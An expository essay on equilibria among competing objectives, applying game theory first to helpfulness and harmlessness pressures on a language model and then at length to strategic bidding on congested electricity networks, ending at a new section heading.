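# How a model behaves when its competing objectives have several equilibria, or none

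## Objectives as players, and what an equilibrium says about behaviour

Developers steer a language model with several objectives at once, each of which gives every possible output a score. A helpfulness objective, for example, scores an output by how well it does what the user asked, and a harmlessness objective scores it by how little harm it could cause. For most requests, the same output scores highest on both. When it doesn't, the model's behaviour depends on how its developers combined the objectives.

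Developers can add the scores together with fixed weights and maximise the total, or they can let the pressure behind each objective adjust to the pressure behind the other. In the second case, if the behaviour settles, it does so at a point where neither side would gain by adjusting further. Such a point is called an equilibrium in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. A game may have one equilibrium, several or none, so a developer who knows every score may still be unable to predict what the model will do.

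Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, though a few might want to cause harm. The model could give a full answer, with the products, the gas and the quantities. It could give a partial answer, which only names the products to keep apart. It could refuse. Or it could produce a muddle, with the dangerous details scattered among so many warnings that a careful user learns nothing. The scores and base probabilities below are illustrative, and I calculated the last three columns using the formula in the next part.

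| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight sum | Base model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 60% | 55% | 27% | 2% |
| Partial answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 30% | 66% | 98% |
| Refusal | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 15% | 14% | 7% | under 1% |
| Muddle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

### One combined score

With weights of one half each, the partial answer has the highest total. Developers seldom train a model to maximise such a total and nothing else, because the scores usually come from a learned reward model, and a policy (the model's set of output probabilities) may exploit that reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the output probabilities away from those of the base model, which is the model as it stood before these objectives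 came in. The penalty's strength is τ. The policy that maximises expected score minus penalty is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/τ) / Z

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability for output y, S(y) is the combined score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A large τ keeps the model near its base behaviour. A small τ pushes nearly all the probability onto the best-scoring output, as the right-hand columns of the table show.

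There is exactly one such policy, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy π, a rearrangement of terms shows that

expected score − τ · KL(π‖π₀) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π‖π\*)

The term τ · log Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so any policy other than π\* does strictly worse. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus and argues that the penalised objective is strictly concave, or dome-shaped, so only one policy maximises it.

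The penalty produces this uniqueness, which adding the scores together would not do alone. If the full answer and the refusal were the only options, both would total 2.5, and without a penalty every mixture of the two would be equally good. With a penalty of any strength, the model keeps the base model's ratio between them, here four full answers to each refusal (own calculation). The result applies only to output probabilities. Many settings of a network's internal parameters can produce the same probabilities, and a training run may stop short of the optimum.

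Much alignment training uses a combined score of this kind, which leaves no game to analyse. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward in many deployments of reinforcement learning from human feedback is a weighted combination of helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness, style and other criteria. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes an experiment with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness. When the rewards are combined linearly, the problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, according to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026).

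The objectives still conflict when there is a single optimum. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both objectives performed worse than those trained on one, and traces part of the interference to neurons that both objectives share. Fixed weights also commit the developer to one trade-off. At τ = 0.1, the model in the table gives the partial answer 98% of the time, which suits equal weights. For a user who puts a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the full answer would score 3.7 and the partial answer 3.0 (own calculation), but the trained model almost never gives the full answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves the general version of this result for small τ.

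Competing objectives form a game only when the pressure they put on the model changes in response to what the model does. A method may use the term "multipliers", which in constrained optimisation normally adjust, and still hold them fixed. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this openly and describes the result as reward shaping. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) deals with training in which some objectives are constraints with thresholds. In a primal-dual method, the multiplier on a constraint rises while the model falls short of the threshold and drops when the model exceeds it, so model and multiplier respond to each other. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes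 the same distinction. It classes methods that optimise one aggregate of everybody's utility as "non-game", however many parties the aggregate includes.

### Objectives that respond to each other

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. An objective can be a player without having intentions, as long as some procedure sets the pressure behind it to raise the objective's payoff.

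Helpfulness and harmlessness can each put light or heavy pressure on the model asked about cleaning products. If both press lightly, the model gives the partial answer. If only one presses heavily, the model gives the output that scores highest on that objective. If both press heavily, it gives the muddle. The payoffs are the scores from the first table, with the helpfulness score first in each cell.

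| | Harmlessness light | Harmlessness heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness light** | 3, 3 (partial answer) | 1, 4 (refusal) |
| **Helpfulness heavy** | 4, 1 (full answer) | 0, 0 (muddle) |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. Helpfulness's best response is heavy when harmlessness is light (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and light when harmlessness is heavy (1 rather than 0). The same holds with the roles exchanged. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices that are all best responses to one another, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player makes one definite choice. In one the model answers in full, and in the other it refuses. The partial answer, which the equal-weight sum ranked highest, is not an equilibrium, because either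 player would gain by switching from light to heavy.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities, and here each presses heavily half the time. Each player's expected payoff is then 2 whichever option it chooses, and the four outputs, including the muddle, appear equally often (own calculation). *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis* (Cachon and Netessine, 2012) describes a further hazard of having several equilibria, which is that players who choose simultaneously may each play their part in a different one. If helpfulness plays its part in the full-answer equilibrium while harmlessness plays its part in the refusal equilibrium, both press heavily and the output is the muddle, which is worst for both.

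Other games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the dangerous detail can go in the opening or the closing paragraph, and the harmlessness procedure can check only one of the two paragraphs. Helpfulness scores 1 if the detail gets through, and harmlessness scores 1 if it does not.

| | Check opening | Check closing |
|---|---|---|
| **Detail in opening** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Detail in closing** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

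In every cell of the table, one of the players would gain by switching, so the switching never ends. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player choosing each paragraph half the time. "Mixed" refers to randomness in the players' choices. A language model samples its outputs at random anyway, so varied answers are not evidence of a mixed equilibrium.

So far both players have moved at the same time. If one is instead the leader, it moves first, anticipating the follower's response. In the light-or-heavy game, the order of moves determines which of the two pure equilibria occurs. If helpfulness leads, it presses heavily, harmlessness responds lightly, and the model answers in full. The model refuses if harmlessness leads instead.

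The most important structure in later sections is a game with several leaders and a common follower. Hu and Ralph's *Using EPECs to model bilevel games in restructured electricity markets* treats a game of this kind, in which each leader solves an optimisation problem that has the follower's reaction as a constraint. Such a game is called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC. When several objectives each set an incentive for one language model, the objectives are the leaders and the model is the follower. If the model maximises total incentive minus a KL penalty, its reaction is the formula given earlier, with the total incentive in place of S.

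### When an equilibrium exists

The standard theorem, which Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman (2009), in *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games*, state under the names of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg, guarantees at least one pure equilibrium under these conditions:

- Each player's set of choices is compact and convex. Compact means, for ordinary numerical choices, bounded and including its own edges. Convex means that anything between two permitted choices is also permitted.
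- Payoffs are continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's choice never makes a payoff jump.
- Each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice. For any payoff level, the choices that achieve at least that level form a convex set. When the choice is a single number, this rules out two separate peaks with a dip between them.

The game about paragraphs fails the convexity condition because there is no option between "opening" and "closing". If players can instead choose each option with some probability, the strategy sets become convex and the expected payoffs linear. The theorem then gives Nash's result that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed.

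In an EPEC, the condition that usually fails is quasi-concavity. Even when the follower's problem is simple and has a single solution, that solution can bend sharply where a change in a leader's choice makes one of the follower's constraints start or stop binding. For example, suppose the leader is a seller who sets a price p between 0 and 10, and the follower is a buyer with two uses for the product. The buyer gives up one use entirely at a price of 3 and cuts back the other only slowly, so purchases are 10 − 3p up to a price of 3 and 1.3 − 0.1p above it. The seller's revenue rises to 8.3 at a price of 1.67, falls to 3.0 at a price of 3, and rises again to 4.2 at a price of 6.50 (own calculation). Revenue is at least 4 at prices between 0.46 and 2.87 and between 5 and 8, whereas quasi-concavity would require those prices to form a single interval.

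A payoff with two peaks causes no problem for a single seller. With several leaders, another leader's choice can gradually raise one peak above the other, and when it does, the best response jumps from one price to the other. Cachon and Netessine show how this removes equilibria. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is a point where the players' best-response curves cross, and a curve that jumps can pass the other without meeting it. Hu and Ralph find a case with no pure equilibrium in an electricity market, though a mixed equilibrium still exists there because the choice sets are compact and the payoffs continuous. In one important class of games, every player's best response rises when the others raise their choices. Upward jumps cannot remove all the crossings in these games, so a pure equilibrium exists even without quasi-concavity.

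Because of the extra peaks, we also need weaker notions of equilibrium. A local equilibrium is a point where no player gains from a small change, though a large one might help. The seller's price of 6.50 is a local equilibrium, although it earns about half of what 1.67 would. A stationary point meets every player's first-order conditions, which roughly means that each player's payoff has zero slope or the player is at a limit. Such a point can even be a minimum of a player's payoff. Hu and Ralph use software to find stationary points and then check whether these are local equilibria, because searching directly for true equilibria is much harder. The search can also miss some equilibria, since an equilibrium need not be stationary unless the constraints satisfy a technical independence condition. They argue that local equilibria are meaningful in themselves because real players often make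 only small adjustments. This seems true of gradient training too, which proceeds by small steps.

### When there is only one

Existence conditions say nothing about the number of equilibria. Lasaulce and colleagues know of no general uniqueness theorem for quasi-concave games, and the results that do exist ask for more. One small game shows three of them at work (own calculations throughout). Let helpfulness and harmlessness choose pressures h and s between 0 and 10, with payoffs

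−(h − 5 − k(s − 5))² for helpfulness, and −(s − 5 − k(h − 5))² for harmlessness.

Each player's best pressure is 5 + k × (the other's pressure − 5), kept between 0 and 10. Each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own pressure for every value of k. With k = ½, the only equilibrium is at 5 and 5. With k = 2, there are three equilibria, where the pressures are equal at 0, 5 or 10. With k = 1, every pair of equal pressures from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium.

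**Diagonal strict concavity**, a condition from Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), guarantees that a game has at most one equilibrium. The vector Φ lists the slope of each player's payoff in its own choice, multiplied by a fixed positive weight for each player if needed. The condition holds if (x − y) · (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) is negative for any two different combinations of choices x and y. This means that when all players move from one combination to another, their marginal gains must on balance fall along the way. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) gives a short proof that the condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose x and y were both equilibria. At x, no player could gain by moving towards y, and at y, no player could gain by moving towards x. Writing these facts as inequalities on the slopes and adding them over all players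 shows that the product is zero or positive, which contradicts the condition. In the pressure game the product is −2(Δh² + Δs² − 2kΔhΔs), where Δh and Δs are the differences in the two pressures. It is negative for any two different combinations exactly when k lies between −1 and 1.

Best responses contract if each round brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. All paths then lead to one equilibrium. For two players, it is enough that the absolute slope of each best response stays below some fixed number less than one everywhere. With a slope of k = ½, a helpfulness pressure of 9 leads to a harmlessness pressure of 7, which leads to a helpfulness pressure of 6, then 5.5, and so on towards 5. With k = 2, the distance from 5 doubles with each response, so a start at 5.1 ends at 10 and a start at 4.9 ends at 0. Cachon and Netessine call this test the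 most restrictive of the usual methods and the easiest to check. They warn that a contraction near the equilibrium is not sufficient, since players who start further away may never reach it.

**A strictly concave potential.** Some games have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that a game with compact, convex choice sets and a smooth, strictly concave potential has only one equilibrium, even if players can coordinate their random choices through shared signals. The pressure game has the potential −(h − 5)² − (s − 5)² + 2k(h − 5)(s − 5), which is again strictly concave exactly when k lies between −1 and 1. Such a game is close to the weighted sum because its equilibrium maximises one function, although that function need not be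 a sum of the objectives.

The tests agree in this example because it is simple, but in general a game may pass one and fail another. Even a game that fails all of them may have a single equilibrium. In the game about paragraphs, Rosen's product is exactly zero under equal weights and no other weights satisfy his condition, yet the game has only one equilibrium (own calculation). EPECs are harder because uniqueness arguments rely on continuous best responses, and bends in the follower's response can break that continuity.

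### Strategies, behaviour and payoffs

"The equilibrium is unique" can mean that the players' strategies are unique, that the resulting behaviour is unique, or that each player's payoff is unique. Only the behaviour matters to a user. A developer who wants to know how much harmlessness contributed to an answer also needs the strategies to be unique, and needs the payoffs to tell how much an objective loses in securing the behaviour it favours. In the light-or-heavy game, all three differ between the two pure equilibria, but in other games one can differ while another stays the same.

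Suppose harmlessness and honesty both favour adding a warning, and the model adds it once their combined pressure reaches 2. Each objective gains 3 from the warning and loses 1 for each unit of pressure it applies. Every division of the 2 units is then a pure equilibrium, because less pressure from either objective would lose the warning and more would be wasted. These equilibria form a continuum, with each objective's payoff ranging from 1 to 3, but the model adds the warning in all of them (own calculation). Now suppose instead that the two objectives must choose the same place for the warning, either the opening or the closing, and neither prefers one over the other. There are then two pure equilibria, which have identical payoffs but produce different texts.

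Fixing the leaders' strategies may also leave behaviour undetermined, because the follower can have several best responses to them. Cai and colleagues note that the usual definition of a leader-follower equilibrium assumes that one response has been selected. A KL penalty removes this ambiguity for a language model, because the formula gives one policy for each total incentive, but it does not determine how the objectives divide that total. Similarly, in Hu and Ralph's electricity market, a range of equilibrium bids produces the same schedule of power. The uniqueness theorem in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the model's policy and the total incentive behind it, but not the individual incentives. Each objective's payoff in that game depends on its own incentive, so the theorem does not show that the payoffs are unique either.

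## Bidding on a congested electricity network: one equilibrium, a continuum, or none

Wholesale electricity markets are a well-studied game with several leaders and one follower. Generators submit bids, and a system operator then decides how much each produces. Hu and Ralph analyse versions small enough to solve by hand. Such a market may have a single equilibrium with trade, a continuum of equilibria, or no pure equilibrium, depending on the network and on how much power one line can carry.

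### The market

Generators and consumers are located at the nodes of a network, which are joined by lines. Generator i's cost of producing q units is Aᵢq + Bᵢq². It submits a bid of the same form, aᵢq + bᵢq², which need not be truthful. Consumers bid in the same way for the benefit they get from power. The operator treats all bids as truthful and chooses the schedule that minimizes total cost minus consumers' benefits, subject to production equaling consumption and no line exceeding its limit.

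The price at each node is the bid cost of one more unit there, aᵢ + 2bᵢqᵢ. This price is the same at every node unless a line is full, in which case power can cost more at some nodes than at others.

For most of their analysis, Hu and Ralph fix bᵢ at its true value Bᵢ, so that each bidder chooses only aᵢ. A generator's profit is then

fᵢ = (aᵢ − Aᵢ)qᵢ + Bᵢqᵢ²

A higher bid raises the price the generator receives but reduces the quantity it sells. Each bidder knows everyone's costs and works out how the operator will respond to any bid. The operator's problem has exactly one solution for any set of bids, and that solution changes continuously with the bids.

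### What a full line does to a payoff

As a generator raises its bid, its sales fall along a line made of straight pieces. The slope changes at breakpoints, where a transmission line fills up or another bidder enters or leaves the market. Between breakpoints, profit is a concave function of the bid. Any failure of quasi-concavity must therefore come from the breakpoints. The slope of profit is

fᵢ′ = qᵢ + (aᵢ − Aᵢ + 2Bᵢqᵢ) · qᵢ′

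where qᵢ′ is the slope of sales, which is zero or negative. The bracket is positive whenever the generator makes a profit. If sales start to fall faster at a breakpoint, the slope of profit drops, which is compatible with a single peak. If sales start to fall more slowly, the slope of profit jumps up. Profit may then dip at the breakpoint and rise to a second peak beyond it.

Hu and Ralph's existence theorem (their Theorem 4) rules out the upward jump. It requires that, for any bids by the others and at every breakpoint w where generator i makes a profit,

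lim(v↑w) qᵢ′(v) ≥ lim(v↓w) qᵢ′(v)

The condition requires that when a generator raises its bid past a breakpoint, its sales keep falling at least as fast as before. For consumers, whose purchases count as negative quantities, the inequality is reversed. If every bidder meets the condition, the market has at least one pure equilibrium, and nobody makes a loss in it.

The condition holds when no line can reach its limit and every bidder always trades. It also holds on any network without congestion when the consumers are identical and do not bid, even if some generators drop out. With one generator and one consumer at opposite ends of a single line, it holds whatever the line's limit.

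### The same power at a range of prices

Hu and Ralph's two-node example has one generator, with cost q + q², and one consumer, for whom x units are worth 10x − x². Bids a₁ and a₂ can be anything from 0 to 100. With no limit on the line, the operator schedules (a₂ − a₁)/4 units whenever the consumer's bid is the higher. The best responses are

a₁ = (a₂ + 2)/3 for the generator, and a₂ = (a₁ + 20)/3 for the consumer,

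and they cross at a₁ = 3.25 and a₂ = 7.75. The generator sells 1.125 units at a price of 5.5. Truthful bids of 1 and 10 would have given the same price but twice the trade (own calculation).

This is the only equilibrium with trade. Hu and Ralph present it as the equilibrium of the market, but their best-response formulas also allow equilibria without trade. If the generator bids at least 10 and the consumer at most 1, neither can make trade worthwhile by changing only its own bid (own calculation).

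Now suppose that the line can carry only 1 unit. It is full whenever a₂ − a₁ is at least 4. The equilibria with trade are now all the pairs of bids with

a₂ − a₁ = 4 and 7 ≤ a₂ ≤ 8.

At each of these pairs of bids, the line is just full. If the generator lowers its bid, it sells the same unit for less. If it raises its bid, it loses at least as much from lower sales as it gains from the higher price. The consumer faces the same tradeoff in reverse. The generator's payoff therefore has a sharp peak at the bid above which its sales start to fall. A small change in the consumer's bid moves this peak and the generator's best response with it, so the two best-response curves overlap along a segment instead of crossing at a point.

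All these equilibria deliver exactly 1 unit, but they differ in who gains from it (own calculation):

| Generator's bid | Consumer's bid | Units traded | Price | Generator's profit | Consumer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The total gain is always 7, but the game does not determine how the two sides divide it. The range of possible prices widens as the line's capacity shrinks. For a limit C below 1.125, the price can be anything from 1 + 4C to 10 − 4C, so a line that carries half a unit allows any price from 3 to 8 (own calculation). Someone who knew every cost could predict the flow of power exactly, but could only place the price within this range.

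### Three nodes and no pure equilibrium

The three-node example has generators at nodes 0 and 1 and a consumer at node 2. Generator 0 has cost 2q + 0.1q², and generator 1 is cheaper, with cost q + 0.1q². The consumer reveals her true benefit, 4x − 0.05x², and does not bid strategically. Without line limits, the equilibrium bids are a₀ = 2.23 and a₁ = 1.48.

Electricity spreads over every available path, so some of generator 1's output reaches the consumer through node 0. A quarter of the difference between the two generators' outputs flows along the line between them. Hu and Ralph limit this line to 0.9, so generator 1 can produce at most 3.6 units more than generator 0. The line reaches its limit when a₀ exceeds a₁ by 0.72.

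Until the line is full, each increase of 1 in generator 0's bid reduces its sales by 3.75 units, because generator 1 takes over much of the business. Once the line is full, generator 1 cannot expand unless generator 0 does too. Each increase of 1 then reduces generator 0's sales by only 1.25 units, so the theorem's condition fails.

Suppose generator 1 bids 1.90. Generator 0 then earns 2.53 by bidding 2.26, 2.23 by bidding 2.62, where the line fills, and 2.53 again by bidding 3.14 (own calculation). The bids that earn at least 2.5 form two separate intervals, so the payoff is not quasi-concave. Generator 0 can either bid low to sell more, or bid high, fill the line and sell less at a higher price. The high bid is better if generator 1 bids slightly below 1.90, and the low bid is better if it bids slightly above. Generator 0's best response therefore jumps, and the two best-response curves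 never meet.

We can see what this means by letting the generators take turns to respond. The published formulas needed are

- for generator 0: a₀ = 3.9543 − 0.4286a₁ if a₁ is at most 1.8975, and a₀ = 2.1333 + 0.0667a₁ if a₁ is between 1.8975 and 3.057;
- for generator 1: a₁ = a₀ − 0.72 if a₀ is between 2.2 and 3.64.

If generator 1 starts at 1.48, its bid in the equilibrium without limits, generator 0 responds with 3.32, generator 1 with 2.60, generator 0 with 2.31 and generator 1 with 1.59. The next four bids are 3.27, 2.55, 2.30 and 1.58. The two higher bids then each change by another 0.01, after which all four repeat to two decimal places. The table shows this cycle (own calculation).

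| Who has just moved | a₀ | a₁ | Units consumed | Consumer's price | Profit of generator 0 | Profit of generator 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 0 raises its bid | 3.28 | 1.58 | 7.85 | 3.21 | 3.16 | 6.62 |
| Generator 1 raises its bid | 3.28 | 2.56 | 5.42 | 3.46 | 1.25 | 9.05 |
| Generator 0 cuts its bid | 2.30 | 2.56 | 7.85 | 3.21 | 3.46 | 6.21 |
| Generator 1 cuts its bid | 2.30 | 1.58 | 10.28 | 2.97 | 2.13 | 8.87 |

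Generator 0 begins the cycle by giving up volume and filling the line. Generator 1 can then charge much more without losing the advantage of being cheaper, so it raises its bid until the line is only just full. This makes it worthwhile for generator 0 to return and undercut. Generator 1 responds by cutting its bid, and generator 0 then does better by giving up volume again. Each move benefits the generator that makes it, and consumption nearly doubles and halves again during the cycle. Any other starting bid for generator 1 leads to the same cycle (own calculation).

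The cycle arises if each generator responds only to the other's latest bid. Generators that noticed the pattern would presumably anticipate it. Hu and Ralph leave open whether the lack of an equilibrium means the market is unstable or the model is deficient.

### Why a line may need spare capacity

In the equilibrium without limits, the line between the generators carries 0.94 units. A limit above 0.94 can still remove this equilibrium, because generator 0 can fill the line by raising its bid. If the limit were 1, generator 0 could raise its bid from 2.23 to 3.25 and increase its profit from 2.02 to 3.04. The equilibrium remains only if the line can carry at least 1.34 units, about 43% more than it carries in equilibrium, and between 0.94 and 1.34 there is no pure equilibrium (own calculation).

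*The Effect of the Transmission Grid on Market Power* (Stoft, 1997) explains the same effect with two identical markets, North and South, each with one generator. The generators choose quantities instead of bids. The price in each market is 10 minus the quantity consumed, and each unit costs 1 to produce. Without a line, each generator is a monopolist that produces 4.5 units and sells them at 5.5. With a large line, they compete, and each produces 6 units at a price of 4. No power flows over the line because the two markets are identical, but its presence still lowers the price.

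When the line is very small, there is no pure equilibrium. If both generators produce the same amount and it is less than 6, either can gain by producing slightly more, since half of the extra output can be sold in the other market. This pushes both towards 6. But at 6, either can gain by cutting back and letting imports fill the line, which leaves it the only supplier for the remaining local demand. If the line can carry 0.1 units, this raises its profit from 18 to 19.8 (own calculation). Stoft cites a proof that unequal outputs are not an equilibrium either. A pure equilibrium returns only when the line can carry about 0.52 units, and in that equilibrium no power flows over it.

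The argument needs only two nodes, which casts doubt on another of Hu and Ralph's results. They state that a pure equilibrium always exists on two nodes joined by one line if the consumers are identical and do not bid, but they leave most of the proof as an exercise. This seems to fail when each node has a generator with cost q + q² and a consumer with benefit 10x − x², and the line can carry at most 0.1 units. Without that limit, both generators would bid 2.29 and earn 6.20. With it, either can earn 6.45 by bidding 3.93 if the other still bids 2.29. Once the line is full, a generator that raises its bid by 1 loses only a quarter of a unit of output, rather than three eighths, so the theorem's condition fails. No other pair of bids is a pure equilibrium (own calculation).

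In the three-node market with a limit of 1, the bids 2.23 and 1.48 are only a local equilibrium, because generator 0 could earn half as much again by making a large change to its bid. Puiu and Hauser (2022), in *A fundamental Game Theoretic model and approximate global Nash Equilibria computation*, argue that local equilibria are useful only if players are unwilling to change their strategies drastically in the period under study. With a limit of 0.9, the market does not have even a local equilibrium (own calculation).

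### What the mixed equilibrium would mean

The three-node market does have a mixed equilibrium, and Stoft gives a plain account of what random choices by the generators mean for a line. Sometimes both generators happen to choose similar quantities and the line has room to spare. At other times one chooses much more than the other and the line is full. In his illustration, each generator produces 6 units with probability 20% and 10 units with probability 80%, and the line can carry 1 unit. The outputs differ, and the line is congested, 32% of the time. (He chose these numbers to explain the idea, not as the solution of a particular market.)

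In a true mixed equilibrium, every choice a generator uses earns it the same average profit, and no other choice earns more. The generator therefore has no reason to prefer those exact probabilities, but the other generator would change its behaviour if they were different.

If each generator in the three-node case could choose only between its two bids in the cycle, then in the mixed equilibrium generator 0 would bid 3.28 about 52% of the time and generator 1 would bid 2.56 about 32% of the time. Prices would differ between nodes about 36% of the time (own calculation). This is only a rough guide to the full game, which allows any bid from 0 to 100 and may have quite different equilibrium bids and probabilities. Finding a mixed equilibrium can be hard even in simple models. Stoft reports that it can take tens of millions of arithmetic operations for two markets joined by one weak line.

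From a mixed equilibrium, an analyst could still forecast how often the line will be congested and what the average price will be, but not the price on any given day.

### How many numbers a bid contains

Hu and Ralph concentrate on bids with one number, either aᵢ or bᵢ, because letting bidders choose both generally produces many equilibria, and it is not clear which one an economist should use to compare market designs. With either number alone, the equilibrium tends to be unique when it exists.

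The two-node example without a line limit shows why. A generator that faces a given bid from the consumer cares only about the resulting price and quantity. Many combinations of a₁ and b₁ lead to the same price and quantity, so the generator is indifferent between them. The choice matters to the consumer, however, because a steeper bid from the generator makes the price rise faster as she buys more. Each combination of slopes therefore supports a different equilibrium. The two sides trade 1.5 units if both choose a slope of 0.5, 1.125 units if both choose the true value of 1, and 0.75 units if both choose 2 (own calculation). The price is 5.5 in all three cases. These equilibria differ in how much power people use, whereas those with the full line differed only in what people paid for it.

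Hu and Ralph's numerical tests support this. They generated 30 markets on a three-node network and tried to solve each with bids of a only, b only, and both. In one of their methods, the generators take turns responding, as in the cycle above. With one number per bid, this method settled in all 60 cases, and a separate check confirmed 58 of the results as stationary points. With two numbers, it settled in 27 of 30 cases, but the check confirmed none. For each type of bid, a line was full at the solution in around 25 of the 30 markets, so congestion does not usually prevent the method from finding a candidate. Hu and Ralph think equilibria are likely to exist when lines are either mostly full or mostly uncongested over the whole range of possible bids.

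A more recent model suggests that several equilibria can also arise outside such small examples. In *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints*, Brotcorne, Guillot and colleagues (2026) let each generating company bid separately for each of its technologies, and the operator must also keep total emissions below a cap. When they kept searching after the first equilibrium, they found several at the same cap, with intervals of possible prices. They verified each candidate by checking that no company could gain by changing its bids. To see how a tighter cap would affect prices, a regulator would have to compare one interval with another.

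### Nodal pricing without smooth costs

The examples so far have smoothly rising costs and consumers who buy less when the price goes up. *A Nash Equilibrium Need Not Exist in the Locational Marginal Pricing Mechanism* (Tang and Jain, 2013) drops both features. In its simplest case, a cheap generator at one node and an expensive generator at another serve a fixed demand D at the expensive generator's node. The line between the nodes can carry only C, which is less than D, so the expensive generator is sure to sell at least D − C.

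With no cap on bids, the expensive generator could raise the price without limit, so Tang and Jain add a cap. They prove that there is still no pure equilibrium. If the cheap generator fills the line, the expensive one does best to supply the remaining demand at the cap. The cheap generator then has a reason to raise its price to the cap too. But once both prices are at the cap, the expensive generator can undercut slightly and sell much more. A second example, with three nodes in a row and two competing generators at the node with the demand, also has no pure equilibrium.

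This failure comes from jumps in the payoffs as well as a kink. With constant unit costs and fixed demand, a generator can take a large quantity from the other by bidding slightly lower. Hu and Ralph's argument that a mixed equilibrium must exist relies on continuous payoffs, so it does not directly apply here.

Where equilibria exist under nodal pricing, they can be very wasteful. Tang and Jain describe a market in which the cheapest generator, with a unit cost of 1, could serve the whole demand. Another generator has a unit cost of k. The cheapest generator bids 2k, sells half the demand at that price, and leaves the rest to the other. This is an equilibrium for any k above 1, and production costs (k + 1)/2 times the minimum, or five times when k = 9 (own calculation).

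Tang and Jain also show that if no generator is indispensable and no line would be full under truthful bidding, at least one equilibrium has the lowest possible cost. Other, worse equilibria may also exist. Spare capacity did not guarantee an equilibrium in the three-node market or in Stoft's, where each strategy is a single number. Tang and Jain's generators submit three numbers: two prices and the quantity at which the price changes. The form of the bid therefore affects whether an equilibrium exists, as well as how many there are.

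### Letting the operator move at the same time

All these failures depend on generators anticipating the operator's response. *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2025) removes that feature by having producers choose quantities at the same time as the operator chooses how much power to move between markets. A producer that considers changing its output takes the flows as given. No line fills or empties in response, so the producer's payoff has no kink.

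They prove that a pure equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- Production costs are continuous, convex and increasing, and producing nothing costs nothing.
- The price in each market falls continuously as consumption rises, along a concave curve that reaches zero at some finite quantity.
- The operator maximises a continuous measure of welfare that is concave in consumption.

If prices also fall in a straight line and welfare is consumers' surplus minus production costs, the game has a concave potential. All equilibria then have the same outputs and the same net delivery to each market, and can differ only in the routes the power takes.

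To compare the two timings, Como and colleagues use two markets joined by one line, with one producer in each. If the producers move first and the operator responds, there is one equilibrium when the line's limit is up to about 0.245, and the line is full. There is also one equilibrium when the limit is about 0.255 or higher, but the line then carries less than its limit. Between these values, no pure equilibrium exists. With simultaneous moves, there is exactly one equilibrium at every limit.

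The guarantee has a drawback when the line is large. At any limit of 0.28 or more, both timings lead to a single uncongested equilibrium, but the price is 24/25 with simultaneous moves and 8/9 when the producers move first. Total output is 0.56 and 0.67 respectively (own calculation). A producer that moves first knows that the operator will spread any extra output over both markets, so the price will fall only a little. With simultaneous moves, a producer takes the flows as given and expects all its extra output to stay in its own market and lower the price there, so it produces less. Como and colleagues therefore warn that their model may overestimate markups and welfare losses.

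Como and colleagues also fitted the simultaneous model to the Italian day-ahead market for one hour in October 2024, with 1,444 producers in ten zones. The model correctly predicted that prices would rise from north to south, and it identified one of the two lines that were full. But it did not reproduce the actual prices, and it overestimated production in most zones. The timing alone would lead us to expect underestimates, and they attribute the discrepancy to their simplified demand and cost curves. One hour of data with such large errors from other sources is not enough to determine which timing describes the producers better.

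The operator clears the market only after the bids are in, so the market's rules fit the timing in which producers bid first. A producer large enough to fill a line has good reason to take this into account. The simultaneous model suits producers that are too small to affect the flows, or that do not try to predict them. For other producers, it guarantees an equilibrium by assuming that they do not calculate how to profit from a full line.

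## Investment, risk and trade in energy markets: which equilibria a solver finds

The markets in the previous section were small enough to solve by hand. For larger ones, modellers use a solver, a program that starts from a guess and adjusts it until it reaches an equilibrium or stops without finding one. A solver normally returns one equilibrium per run. If the market has several, the one it returns may depend on the starting guess, and sometimes on details of the program that have nothing to do with the market.

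### Two large firms and a competitive fringe

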